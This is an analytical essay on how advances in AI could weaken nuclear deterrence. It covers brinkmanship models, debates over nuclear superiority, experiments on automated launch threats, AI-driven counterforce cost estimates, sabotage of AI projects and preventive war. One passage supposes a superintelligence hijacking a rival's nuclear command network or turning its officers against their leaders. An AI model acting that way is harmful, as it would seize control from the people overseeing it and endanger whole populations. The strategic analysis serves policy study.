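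When the harm would be enormous, even a small chance of retaliation can deter the leader. A government under nuclear attack may also retaliate out of anger or duty, and the leader can't rule that out. These arguments are strongest when the weaker state's survival is at stake. For lesser disputes, Schelling proposed a threat that doesn't depend on anyone choosing nuclear war.

### Raising a shared risk

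*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells Thomas Schelling's example of two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump, the other has little reason to believe it, because both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may then give in to end the danger. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

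A state in a crisis can do something similar by putting its missiles on alert, scattering its launchers or sending warships close to the enemy's. Each step adds some chance that an accident, a false warning or an officer acting alone will start a war. Strategists call this brinkmanship.

The political scientist Robert Powell turned the idea into mathematical models, notably in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). Two states take turns, and at each turn a state either gives in or stands firm and adds to the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. A state's resolve is the greatest risk it would run to avoid giving in:

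resolve = (value of winning − value of giving in) / (value of winning − value of war)

Suppose the leader and a weaker state dispute a territory that matters far more to the weaker state. All the values are invented.

| | Weaker state | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the dispute | 0 | 5 |
| Giving in | −50 | 0 |
| Nuclear war | −100 | −100 |
| Resolve | 50% | about 5% |

The weaker state can accept about ten times as much risk. If each round of standing firm carries a 2 per cent chance of war, the leader gains from one more round only if it thinks its opponent is more than 41 per cent likely to give in during that round. For the weaker state, a chance just above 2 per cent is enough.

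If both governments knew all these figures, the leader would give in at once and there would be no crisis. Crises happen because each side is unsure how much the other cares. Powell found that under this uncertainty the more resolute state doesn't always win, because it may overestimate its opponent's resolve and back down. The contest is also dangerous whoever wins. If each round carries a 2 per cent risk of war, ten rounds carry a risk of about 18 per cent.

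The leader's military capabilities also affect its resolve. If a first strike and missile defences could cut its losses in a war from 100 to 20, its resolve would rise from 5 to 20 per cent. If they could cut its losses to 5, its resolve would match the weaker state's 50 per cent. The leader might also care more about the dispute, and so be more resolute, if it thought its lead in AI depended on the outcome.

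Brinkmanship works only if each side understands the other's steps. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence. Russian doctrine treats it as continuous pressure in peace and war, using military and non-military measures together. An AI system that relies on Western assumptions when advising Western leaders might therefore mistake an ordinary Russian signal for preparation to attack. The argument is conceptual, and Zatsepina makes no claim about how Russia uses AI.

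### Does the stronger side win confrontations?

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk and is more likely to prevail. He tested this on the International Crisis Behavior dataset, a long-established record of international crises. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013), published in the same issue of *International Organization*, seemed to contradict him. It used Sechser's dataset of compellent threats, which are demands that another state change something, backed by a threat of force. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, gives the number of threats.

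| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states | 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001 |
| Comparison | Larger against smaller arsenals | Nuclear-armed against other states |
| Result | Superior states achieved their goals 53% of the time, inferior ones 15% | Nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed |

Kroenig also counted results by crisis in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, a reply to Sechser and Fuhrmann. The superior state achieved its goals in 11 of the 20 crises (55 per cent) and the inferior state in four (20 per cent), so in some crises neither side did.

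The two sides then criticized each other's evidence. Kroenig argued that Sechser's data must be faulty because they implied that weakness helps. In the online appendix, nuclear-armed states were significantly less successful at making demands in 10 of 29 statistical models. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that weak states have good reasons to resist powerful ones, such as reputation and domestic politics. Kroenig replied that this doesn't explain why weak states would do better when they make the demands.

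Sechser and Fuhrmann found that Kroenig's result lost statistical significance when they credited each state with its allies' nuclear weapons. Kroenig called this unreasonable and pointed to the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and the United States were allies but wanted opposite things. When he instead left out every state that had a nuclear-armed protector, his main findings held.

Kroenig has the stronger argument about allies, but 20 crises is a very small sample. If historians reclassified three of the superior side's 11 successes as failures and found three more successes for the inferior side, the score would be eight to seven. Counting warheads is also a crude way to measure strength. According to Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, David Logan found that numbers of warheads were a poor guide to numbers of delivery vehicles. When he reworked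 Kroenig's analysis, superiority was not a significant factor. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, also tests how sensitive Kroenig's findings are, and its title indicates that they think survivability is what matters.

Others doubt the reasoning. A review of Kroenig's later book (NDU Press, 2018) echoed Glaser and Fetter by questioning whether any leader would think a dispute worth 50 million casualties but not 70 million. In the invented example, a similar reduction in the leader's losses, from 100 to about 70, would raise its resolve only from 4.8 to 6.6 per cent. Superiority would matter much more if it nearly disarmed the other side.

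Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps overlook how crises begin. A state that expects to lose will usually avoid a confrontation, so crises tend to involve well-matched opponents, and the size of their arsenals doesn't predict the outcome. Nuclear strength should matter more when a threat takes its target by surprise, as the American threat to Japan did in 1945. If that is right, the record of past crises may understate the danger of a sudden leap in one side's capabilities, because the weaker side would have no chance to avoid a confrontation.

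Scholars still disagree about whether strategic superiority matters. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, argued against renewed calls for the United States to seek it. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that different crises follow different logics, which would explain why results vary with the cases and methods chosen.

Both datasets mostly concern disputes in which a state wanted something from a rival, but a weaker state mainly wants the leader not to attack it. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, even scholars who doubt that nuclear weapons are useful for coercion tend to accept that they deter a major attack on their owner's territory. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, the leader will struggle to extort concessions by threats alone, but if Kroenig is right, a state with a small arsenal may be safe from invasion and still lose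 most lesser disputes.

### Making retaliation automatic

A government can make its threat more believable by making it harder for itself to back down. In a game of chicken, two cars speed towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. A driver could commit to not swerving by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The table lists the main ways a nuclear state can make it harder for itself to back down. Perimeter and pre-delegation, which the Soviet Union and others adopted to protect their command systems, also do this.

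| Method | Why retaliation becomes more likely | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit public threat | The leader would lose face by not acting | Pressure to start a war the leader no longer wants |
| High alert or launch on warning | Little time for second thoughts | A false alarm |
| Pre-delegation | More people can order a launch | One of them acts without good reason |
| Automated launch | Nobody has to decide at the time | Malfunction or hacking, with nobody to overrule it |

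Automation commits a state most firmly to its threat because a computer doesn't weigh whether a launch makes sense. Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to automated threats in three experiments in Britain, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Vladimir Putin first vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, then explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if it did. In some versions he kept the decision to himself, and in others AI would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's attack.

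People found an explicit threat more believable than a vague one in all three experiments. In the first, the share of the public who thought a nuclear launch likely if NATO intervened rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for intervening fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

Automation had a less consistent effect:

- In the first experiment, it raised the estimated chance of a nuclear launch by about 12 percentage points, and the share strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 11 to 20 per cent.
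- The second experiment left out a sentence telling participants that a computer, and not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.
- Members of Parliament put the chance of a launch at about 39 per cent with or without automation. Even so, they were about nine points less likely to support defying an automated threat.

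Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down. In their August 2026 article, they call the effects "meaningful but modest".

The results support a weaker state's case for automation less than they seem to. In the first experiment, automation also raised participants' estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch, one that would happen even if NATO stayed out, by over 13 points. Deterrence depends on how far w exceeds v, the chance of suffering the damage anyway, and both rose by about the same amount. By that reasoning, automation should have deterred nobody, so the participants who became more cautious were probably reacting to the overall danger. A government that thought a rival's machine might fire by mistake could instead decide to destroy it first.

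Participants in the experiments were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order and that the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove this, because showing the software to its enemy might reveal a weakness. If automated threats work, states also have a reason to bluff about having such a system. Finally, the scenario involved an aggressor protecting its conquest. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is easier to believe, so automating it adds less credibility.

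### Who would automate

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that a state's choice about automating its nuclear weapons depends mainly on how sure it is of its second-strike capability. A confident state has little to gain from an unproven system, and military officers like to keep control of their most destructive weapons. A state that fears losing its leaders or missiles in a first strike may accept a higher risk of accidents for a better chance of retaliating. Horowitz says North Korea, and possibly Pakistan, might be tempted to automate. Autocrats may also like automation because it removes soldiers who could refuse an order.

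Horowitz expects the danger to change over time. People often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later learn what it can do. The danger would be greatest while governments are enthusiastic enough to install AI in nuclear systems before it is reliable. Developers would struggle to show that it is reliable, because there is no record of nuclear attacks to train it on and they would have to use simulations.

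Cold War computers made mistakes of this kind. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. A system built to launch automatically on that warning could have started a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz describe another Soviet program, VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mostly information that fitted their suspicions, and it contributed to a war scare later that year.

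On the other hand, armed forces test their systems thoroughly, and a good warning algorithm could detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. Uncrewed submarines that stayed at sea for months might also make a small nuclear force harder to destroy. Horowitz stresses that evidence is still lacking, because governments have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. The American case fits Horowitz's argument so far. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning and intelligence analysis. But the slow pace of one confident state is weak evidence of what frightened states will do.

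If Horowitz is right, each improvement in the leader's ability to find missiles or break into command networks makes a first strike more likely to succeed, but also gives its rival more reason to hand the launch decision to a machine. Horowitz suggests agreements to keep humans in control of launches, but concedes that the states least sure of their second strike have the least reason to sign. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states strengthen their second-strike forces, which would make automation less tempting. The United States can do this, but the states most tempted to automate are the least able to afford it.

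### Acts that retaliation does not cover

Even an automated threat needs a clear act to punish. A leader can avoid committing one by taking what it wants in pieces, known as salami tactics. Suppose the leader takes the disputed territory from the earlier example in 25 equal parts. The weaker state loses 2 each time, and would rather accept that than lose 100 in a nuclear war. If the weaker state can threaten only a full nuclear attack, the leader can take all 25 parts without giving it a good enough reason to carry out the threat.

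In theory the weaker state could defend each part by creating a small risk of war. The leader gains only 0.2 per part, so a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 should be enough to stop it. But governments can't control risk so precisely. And if the leader tried to take all 25 parts anyway, the chance of war would be about 22 per cent.

Small steps can fail for other reasons. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into the Indian-controlled part of Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the change. India had the stronger conventional army, so it could fight back, and Pakistan withdrew. A weaker actor lacks that advantage against the leader.

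The most important salami tactic for a leader in AI is probably to improve, little by little, its ability to destroy or intercept the weaker state's warheads, rather than to seize land. The leader could add a few radar satellites, place more sensors on the seabed, follow one more submarine and buy another batch of interceptors. No government would start a nuclear war over any one of these steps, but together they could leave the weaker state with almost no warheads that would reach their targets after a first strike by the leader. The weaker state can respond only by improving its own forces as the leader's improve.

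A covert attack can also go unpunished, because the victim has to discover it, identify the attacker, and then decide to retaliate. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, the chance of then identifying the attacker with confidence is 60 per cent, and the chance of the victim then retaliating is 50 per cent, the attacker faces only a 15 per cent risk of punishment. That risk would be far lower if the victim could respond only with nuclear weapons. A state could promise to retaliate on suspicion alone, but the leader would then have less reason to refrain from attacking, because it might be punished for somebody else's attack anyway.

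A threat of punishment is hardest to believe when the leader attacks nobody. Suppose its AI makes its economy and its weapons laboratories grow much faster than anyone else's, until its rivals have to defer to it. They could not point to a particular day on which it had done something wrong. A rival could threaten nuclear war unless the growth stopped, but in any given year it would lose much less by falling further behind than by carrying out the threat, and the leader would know that.

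MAIM is meant to solve this problem by treating some AI research as an act to punish, but then the saboteur is the first to use force. A frightened rival may accept that. Some historians think German leaders were readier to fight in 1914 because they expected Russia to become too strong within a few years. A state's growing power may therefore provoke a desperate attack even when threats can't prevent that growth.

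### Which threats states would carry out

Governments carry out economic threats most readily, as China's mineral restrictions show. Sabotage is a bigger step because the leader may retaliate. But it can be done secretly and, unlike nuclear retaliation, may leave the attacker better off. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and none has ever used them against another nuclear power.

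The table shows how the leader might see these differences. It uses invented figures for the harm each threat would do if carried out and for how likely the leader thinks a nuclear-armed rival is to carry it out.

| Threat | Harm if carried out | Chance after an attempted conquest | Expected loss | Chance after a small encroachment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export cut-off | $10 billion | 90% | $9 billion | 50% | $5 billion |
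| Sabotage of AI projects | $100 billion | 80% | $80 billion | 10% | $10 billion |
| Nuclear retaliation | $10 trillion | 30% | $3 trillion | 0.01% | $1 billion |

On these figures, nuclear retaliation is by far the strongest deterrent to conquest and the weakest deterrent to a small encroachment. Threatening a larger nuclear strike would not help much against encroachment, because the leader doubts that the rival would use nuclear weapons at all. An export cut-off could deter an encroachment worth $4 billion to the leader, but it would hardly affect a decision to go to war.

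A nuclear-armed state can threaten both direct damage and the risk of nuclear war. If it cuts off exports and then sabotages a data centre, the damage may be modest, but each step brings both sides closer to a war that could become nuclear. A state without nuclear weapons can do the same damage but cannot escalate to nuclear war, so the leader only has to decide whether to accept the damage.

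## What happens as the AI gap widens

How well these threats deter depends on how far ahead the leader is in AI, and that lead may grow. A rival seven months behind can soon copy most of what the leader does, but one that is ten years behind might face weapons it doesn't understand.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, has argued in detail that a large AI lead would disarm the weaker side. He wrote the blog essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* and the June 2026 article in AI Frontiers that forecast a tenfold fall in military costs.

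### From cheap engineering to a disarming strike

The argument has four steps:

1. By the mid-2030s, AI agents do most of the design, software and paperwork behind new weapons, so one engineer can do the work of many.
2. The leader's weapons become about ten times cheaper, because aerospace companies spend so much on that kind of work.
3. The leader builds several very large systems at once, including radar satellites to find missile trucks and submarines, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and perhaps 100,000 interceptors in orbit.
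4. A rival without comparable AI still pays the old price for each new silo or submarine, so it can't add weapons as fast as the leader learns to destroy them.

Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead, and thinks only the United States or China could attempt it. The argument does not require superintelligence or better robots.

His evidence for the second step comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

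| Type of spending | Share of the total | Office and engineering work |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Most of it |
| Administration, legal work and sales | 21–22% | Nearly all of it |
| Making and launching the products | 31–51% | Some; the rest is technicians, materials and parts |

Even if AI did everything in the first two rows for free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 per cent of what they spend now, so their costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require them to cut the cost of making and launching their products by 68 to 80 per cent.

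Pimpale also expects AI to lower suppliers' prices. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because its maker spreads the cost of research and testing over few sales. That is a good reason to expect large savings on components that sell in small numbers. But a company building 100,000 interceptors would already spread its design costs over many units, and most of the remaining cost would be materials, chips and labour.

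### Whether the cost-exchange ratio would invert

Pimpale illustrates the change with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack. But that would take a hundredfold fall, and the tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

A first strike helps the leader here because the rival has to buy several missiles for each one that survives. Suppose the rival adds ten missiles at a hypothetical price of $50 million each, and the strike destroys nine. The leader needs 20 more warheads for the strike, each on a missile that also costs $50 million at today's prices. To stop the surviving missile, it needs about 780 more orbiting interceptors, based on the Congressional Budget Office's design for Golden Dome.

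| Leader's extra spending | Today's prices | All prices fall tenfold | Interceptors fall to $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 missiles with one warhead each | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 780 orbiting interceptors | $17.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.16 billion |
| Cost-exchange ratio | 36 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

The ratio favours the leader only in the last column, which uses Pimpale's forecast of $100,000 to build each interceptor and another $100,000 to launch it. The budget office's figure was $22 million. Even then, replacing the satellites every five years would push the ratio back up to about 1.4 over 20 years.

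A rich leader doesn't need a favourable ratio, though. At a tenth of today's price, 100,000 interceptors would cost $220 billion, or $44 billion a year with replacements, about 4 per cent of the American defence budget. At a ratio of 3.6 to 1, the United States could outspend Russia, whose economy is far smaller, but would struggle to outspend China. A tenfold fall in price might therefore be enough to threaten Russia, although Russia would start that race with a much larger arsenal.

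### Where the plan could stall

Pimpale treats production as one of his largest uncertainties. Factories rely heavily on practical knowledge that their staff have never written down, and AI may not speed up learning it. He also expects AI to do little to lower the cost of missile silos, about $21 million each, because most of that cost is manual labour and materials. He suggests storing several ground-based interceptors together to share it.

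Launch capacity is another limit. If each interceptor weighed about a tonne, a rocket that lifted 100 tonnes at a time would have to fly every day for nearly three years to launch 100,000 of them. Pimpale's launch price of $100 per kilogram is about a sixteenth of the current price and depends on rockets that companies can reuse cheaply.

AI can't easily shorten the time it takes to test interceptors. A model can generate thousands of designs in a day, but someone still has to flight-test them against realistic targets, and the present American system had only 20 such tests in about 25 years. A president deciding whether to risk a first strike would want far more tests.

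The interceptors and radar satellites would also need gallium chips and rare-earth magnets. If China were the target, it could withhold them to slow construction. It would have plenty of warning, because nobody can hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Pimpale accepts that rivals would react to such a visible project, but expects the leader to answer each countermeasure faster than they could devise the next.

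The further a rival falls behind in AI, the more it would have to pay to match the leader's weapons. If AI cuts military costs tenfold over eight years at a steady rate, and rivals follow the same path later, a rival seven months behind would pay only about 18 per cent more than the leader for the same weapon. A rival three years behind would pay about 2.4 times as much. One that gained nothing from AI would pay ten times as much by the end of the eight years. China is now much closer to the first case than to the last.

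### Claims about superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers superintelligence and reaches a stronger conclusion. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted 100 hours and the coalition lost 292 people. He thinks such a lead would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. Better sensors would find submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces from inside the country, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If AI improved itself very quickly, he thinks a lead of only months could be enough.

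Aschenbrenner's comparison with the 1991 Gulf War shows what a technological lead does to a conventional army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons and could not strike American cities, so the war is little evidence about a rival that can. He also cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of what Iran fired. That figure included slow drones, and the American Physical Society's estimate for ballistic missiles alone was much lower. His other examples depend on technology that nobody has invented yet. It may be possible, but no one can say how long it would take to build in the numbers required.

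In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and writes that a state without an equivalent, facing a military that had it, would be like mice at war with humans. The comparison is about defence, and a state that relies on punishment doesn't need to win battles.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more doubtful that a sudden strike would succeed but no more hopeful about the long run. It considers a disarming strike alone unlikely to work, because the attacker would have to hit everything at once and the defender can cheaply add decoys. It finds a strike combined with partial missile defence more plausible. The leader might also grow so much stronger that it could extract one concession after another without striking. On this view, an arsenal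 only gives the weaker state time, which is useful if that state can catch up in AI.

The essay therefore reaches a different verdict for each kind of rival:

- **China** would probably keep its deterrent, because its own AI industry could help it answer each new threat.
- **Russia** would keep its warheads for a long time, but its economy and the rest of its military would become obsolete.
- **Small nuclear states** are the easiest to disarm, and the most exposed to economic pressure.

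The author compares Russia's prospects with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which the United States outgrew economically without defeating it in war. But the Soviet collapse had many domestic causes, and a poor nuclear state loses influence well before it loses independence. North Korea is a counterexample to the Soviet case. Its economy has been tiny beside its enemies' for decades and it depends heavily on China for trade, yet no one has invaded it or dictated its policies.

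### Submarines that outlast the science

Nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and plans to finish it in 2031. The United States expects to keep the class in service until late in the century, so the designers had to guess how well anyone could detect submarines in the 2070s.

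*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, shows how AI could make such a guess wrong. In its scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, before the last of the twelve submarines had gone on its first patrol, the field would have made as much progress as in a century at the old pace. On the same assumptions, the science that planners expected around 2080, at the end of the submarines' service, would arrive by about 2035. If AI only doubled the pace, it would arrive around 2055, midway through their service.

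Over a long period, faster research favours the side searching for submarines, because the leader could replace small sensors and drones every few years, while a submarine's owner must keep the same hull for decades. But the leader would still have to deploy a network of sensors in distant seas, and research on quieter submarines would speed up too.

Some parts of a nuclear force can change faster. A navy can change its patrol routes within weeks. China built its new silo fields in roughly the first half of this decade, and a large missile shield would probably take at least as long to build. A weaker state that watches closely can therefore respond in time to some visible projects, but it has little defence against a secret advance in detection.

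### Months, years, or no comparable AI

The table gives a judgement of how each kind of threat would fare. "Several years" means roughly three to five.

| Threat | Rival months behind | Rival several years behind | Leader has superintelligence, rival has nothing comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Holds, except perhaps for small arsenals caught by surprise | Large forces on alert probably hold; small ones are in serious doubt | Holds at first, then depends on what the leader has built |
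| Sabotage of AI projects | Most useful, since a short delay can close the gap | Harder to carry out, and a short delay changes little | Probably too late |
| Strikes on data centres | Costly for the leader, but bearable | Weaker, as the leader spreads and guards its sites | Slows the use of AI without removing it |
| Cutting off chips and minerals | Strong where the leader has no other supplier | Weaker as new refineries open | Strong only until the leader builds substitutes |

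The threat of nuclear retaliation lasts longest because the leader can't escape it until it has turned its AI into satellites, sensors and interceptors. Sabotage loses its force as a threat first, since the leader can keep copies of a trained model in many places, and Pimpale points out that destroying data centres mainly hinders the training of new models. Strikes on data centres would still hurt the leader because it needs huge numbers of chips to run millions of AI engineers at once.

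The last column is the least certain. If superintelligence could take over a rival's command network or turn its officers against their leaders, it might disarm the rival without new hardware. Nuclear command systems are isolated, which is a reason to doubt this, but most evidence about their security involves attackers much weaker than a superintelligence.

### The closing window

A weaker state that sees its deterrent fading may go to war while it still can. Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* explained wars of this kind, and *Demonstrating Restraint* adapts Powell's model to AI.

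Two states might dispute something that yields 5 a year for 20 years, or 100 in all. The weaker state would have a 40 per cent chance of winning it all if they fought now, and each side would lose 10 from the war itself, so fighting now would be worth 30 to the weaker state. Once the leader's new weapons were ready, the weaker state's chance of winning would fall to 10 per cent, and fighting would be worth nothing to it.

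Both states would do better if the leader let the weaker state have 30 and they avoided war. But the leader could take everything back after the new weapons arrived, when the weaker state would no longer find it worthwhile to resist. The leader can reliably hand over only what the prize yields before then. If the weapons are four years away, that is worth 20, and the weaker state does better by fighting. If they are eight years away, it is worth 40, and the weaker state does better by waiting. At six years, the two choices are equally good. War can therefore happen even though both governments know all the figures, because the leader can't commit to keeping the deal once it has the weapons.

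Nuclear weapons make preventive war much less attractive. If each side would lose more in a war than the prize is worth, the weaker state would rather give up the whole prize than fight. It would start a nuclear war only if it expected something about as bad from waiting, such as conquest. The fear of running out of time to act is more likely to lead to sabotage, hasty alerts and limited strikes than to nuclear war, though any of these might still escalate.

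How quickly the AI gap widens matters as much as its size. Pruet and colleagues argue that a trailing state has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, because it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If AI suddenly gave the leader a decisive advantage, the trailing state would have a much stronger reason to attack. Governments may also misjudge the timing. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that the Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised Washington in 1957. A state could attack to stop an advance that was still years away, or fail to notice one that was nearly complete.

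One historical case suggests that a state with a large lead may show restraint. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to dominate the Soviet Union. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* attributes this to ethical, political and normative limits. Limited military capability also played a part, since the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and few ways to deliver them. The Soviet Union responded to the American lead by catching up rather than starting a war.

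### What the weaker side can do

Building more weapons works best at first. Nuclear missiles are a mature technology, and a country doesn't need advanced AI to make them in bulk. But the return on that spending falls as the leader's costs fall, so it may be worthwhile for a poor state for only a few years.

Going on higher alert is quicker and cheaper. Scattering missile trucks or preparing to launch on warning takes away the leader's best opportunity, a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information that a massive air or space attack is crossing its border. Pimpale quotes a Chinese military text that accepts launching before enemy warheads land. But higher alert also raises the risk of accidents. In 1967 a solar flare knocked out American early-warning radars, and officials at first suspected Soviet jamming.

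Early sabotage can keep the gap from opening, but it puts theft at risk. Pimpale thinks several kinds of cyberattack together might delay the leader by some months. Spies who have broken into a laboratory can also copy its methods, which helps their own country directly, but they lose that access if the laboratory discovers the sabotage. Pimpale expects a sensible intelligence service to steal in normal times and save sabotage for when the leader seems about to turn its AI into weapons.

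The weaker state's remaining choice is to bargain. The leader would judge any offer against the stronger position it expected to hold later, so Pimpale warns that the terms may look shockingly unfair given the present gap. He suggests that the weaker state might have to offer minerals, access to its markets or its claims in space. He thinks the weaker state should usually accept, because the terms would only get worse. But it would be conceding in return for a promise about the leader's future conduct, and the concessions would remove some of its few means of enforcing that promise.

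The Institute for Law & AI expects countries that fear losing their deterrent to try high-risk strategies to keep it. One is to build a bomb designed to spread as much fallout as possible and threaten to explode it on their own soil, where no defence could intercept it. Pimpale notes that most of the fallout would land near the explosion, that the leading state could prepare for the rest, and that other countries would punish the state that built the bomb. The threat would also be hard to believe, because the state would have to poison its own people first.

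### What the leader can promise

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest, describes two main obstacles to convincing rivals that the United States would not abuse a decisive lead. A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer, and a government that is sincere now may change its mind or lose the next election.

The leader can't do much to reassure its rivals by spending money to show good intentions. Suppose a war with them would cost the leader 50, and domination would be worth 200 to an aggressive leader but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would pay up to 50 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 250, because reassuring its rivals would avoid the war and also let it dominate them later. Rivals therefore can't tell from the payment which kind of leader they face.

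A promise works better if breaking it costs more than domination is worth, which here means more than 200. Public pledges fall short, since voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to a state that had become dominant. Patell and Guest consider several stronger measures:

- **Rules inside the government.** Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including covert ones. This would slow a president down, but a determined one might find a way round it.
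- **Rules inside the AI.** Developers could train models to respect other countries' sovereignty. This is close to Delaney's idea, and rivals would have the same trouble checking it.
- **Hostages abroad.** The United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word.
- **Weapons that work only in defence.** Interceptors or drones might fire only after an attack on their owner. Both sides would have to trust the software that decides whether an attack has happened.

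The hostage chips seem the most useful of these measures because a rival could count them. Pimpale suggests placing recent weapon designs or model weights with a third party as another hostage, to be released to the weaker state if the leader cheated. Their release would restore some of the weaker state's lost power, and the hostage would not lose value as the leader grew richer. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today.

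America's reputation also matters. The United States and Israel attacked Iran five days after the paper came out on 23 February 2026, and a government in Beijing or Pyongyang could now reasonably give American promises less weight.

### Whether the leader has reason to accept limits

Past arms control worked best when both sides had something to fear. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972, when neither wanted to pay for a race. In 2002, with Russia much weaker, the United States withdrew from the treaty. Pimpale concludes that a leading state has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the lagging side. Aschenbrenner argues that a race to superintelligence would make any agreement unstable, because a state would gain so much by breaking it and getting there first.

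The lagging side can change that calculation if it can still do harm. Suppose the leader values domination at 50 units and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If pursuing domination raised the chance of that war by more than five percentage points, the leader would be better off accepting limits. Sabotage can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Pimpale thinks that if sabotage became damaging enough, the leader might agree to slow its AI development in return for an end to the attacks. Both arguments favour bargaining early, while the weaker side can still make credible threats.

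The leader may also be unsure of staying ahead. If it values dominating its rival at 50 and being dominated at −100, it should prefer limits that bind both sides unless it is more than two-thirds sure of winning. Chinese models are only months behind, and Pimpale warns that the order could easily reverse, so Washington has some reason to be cautious about China. It has no such reason with Russia or North Korea, which are very unlikely to overtake it, so their bargaining position depends almost entirely on the damage they could still do.
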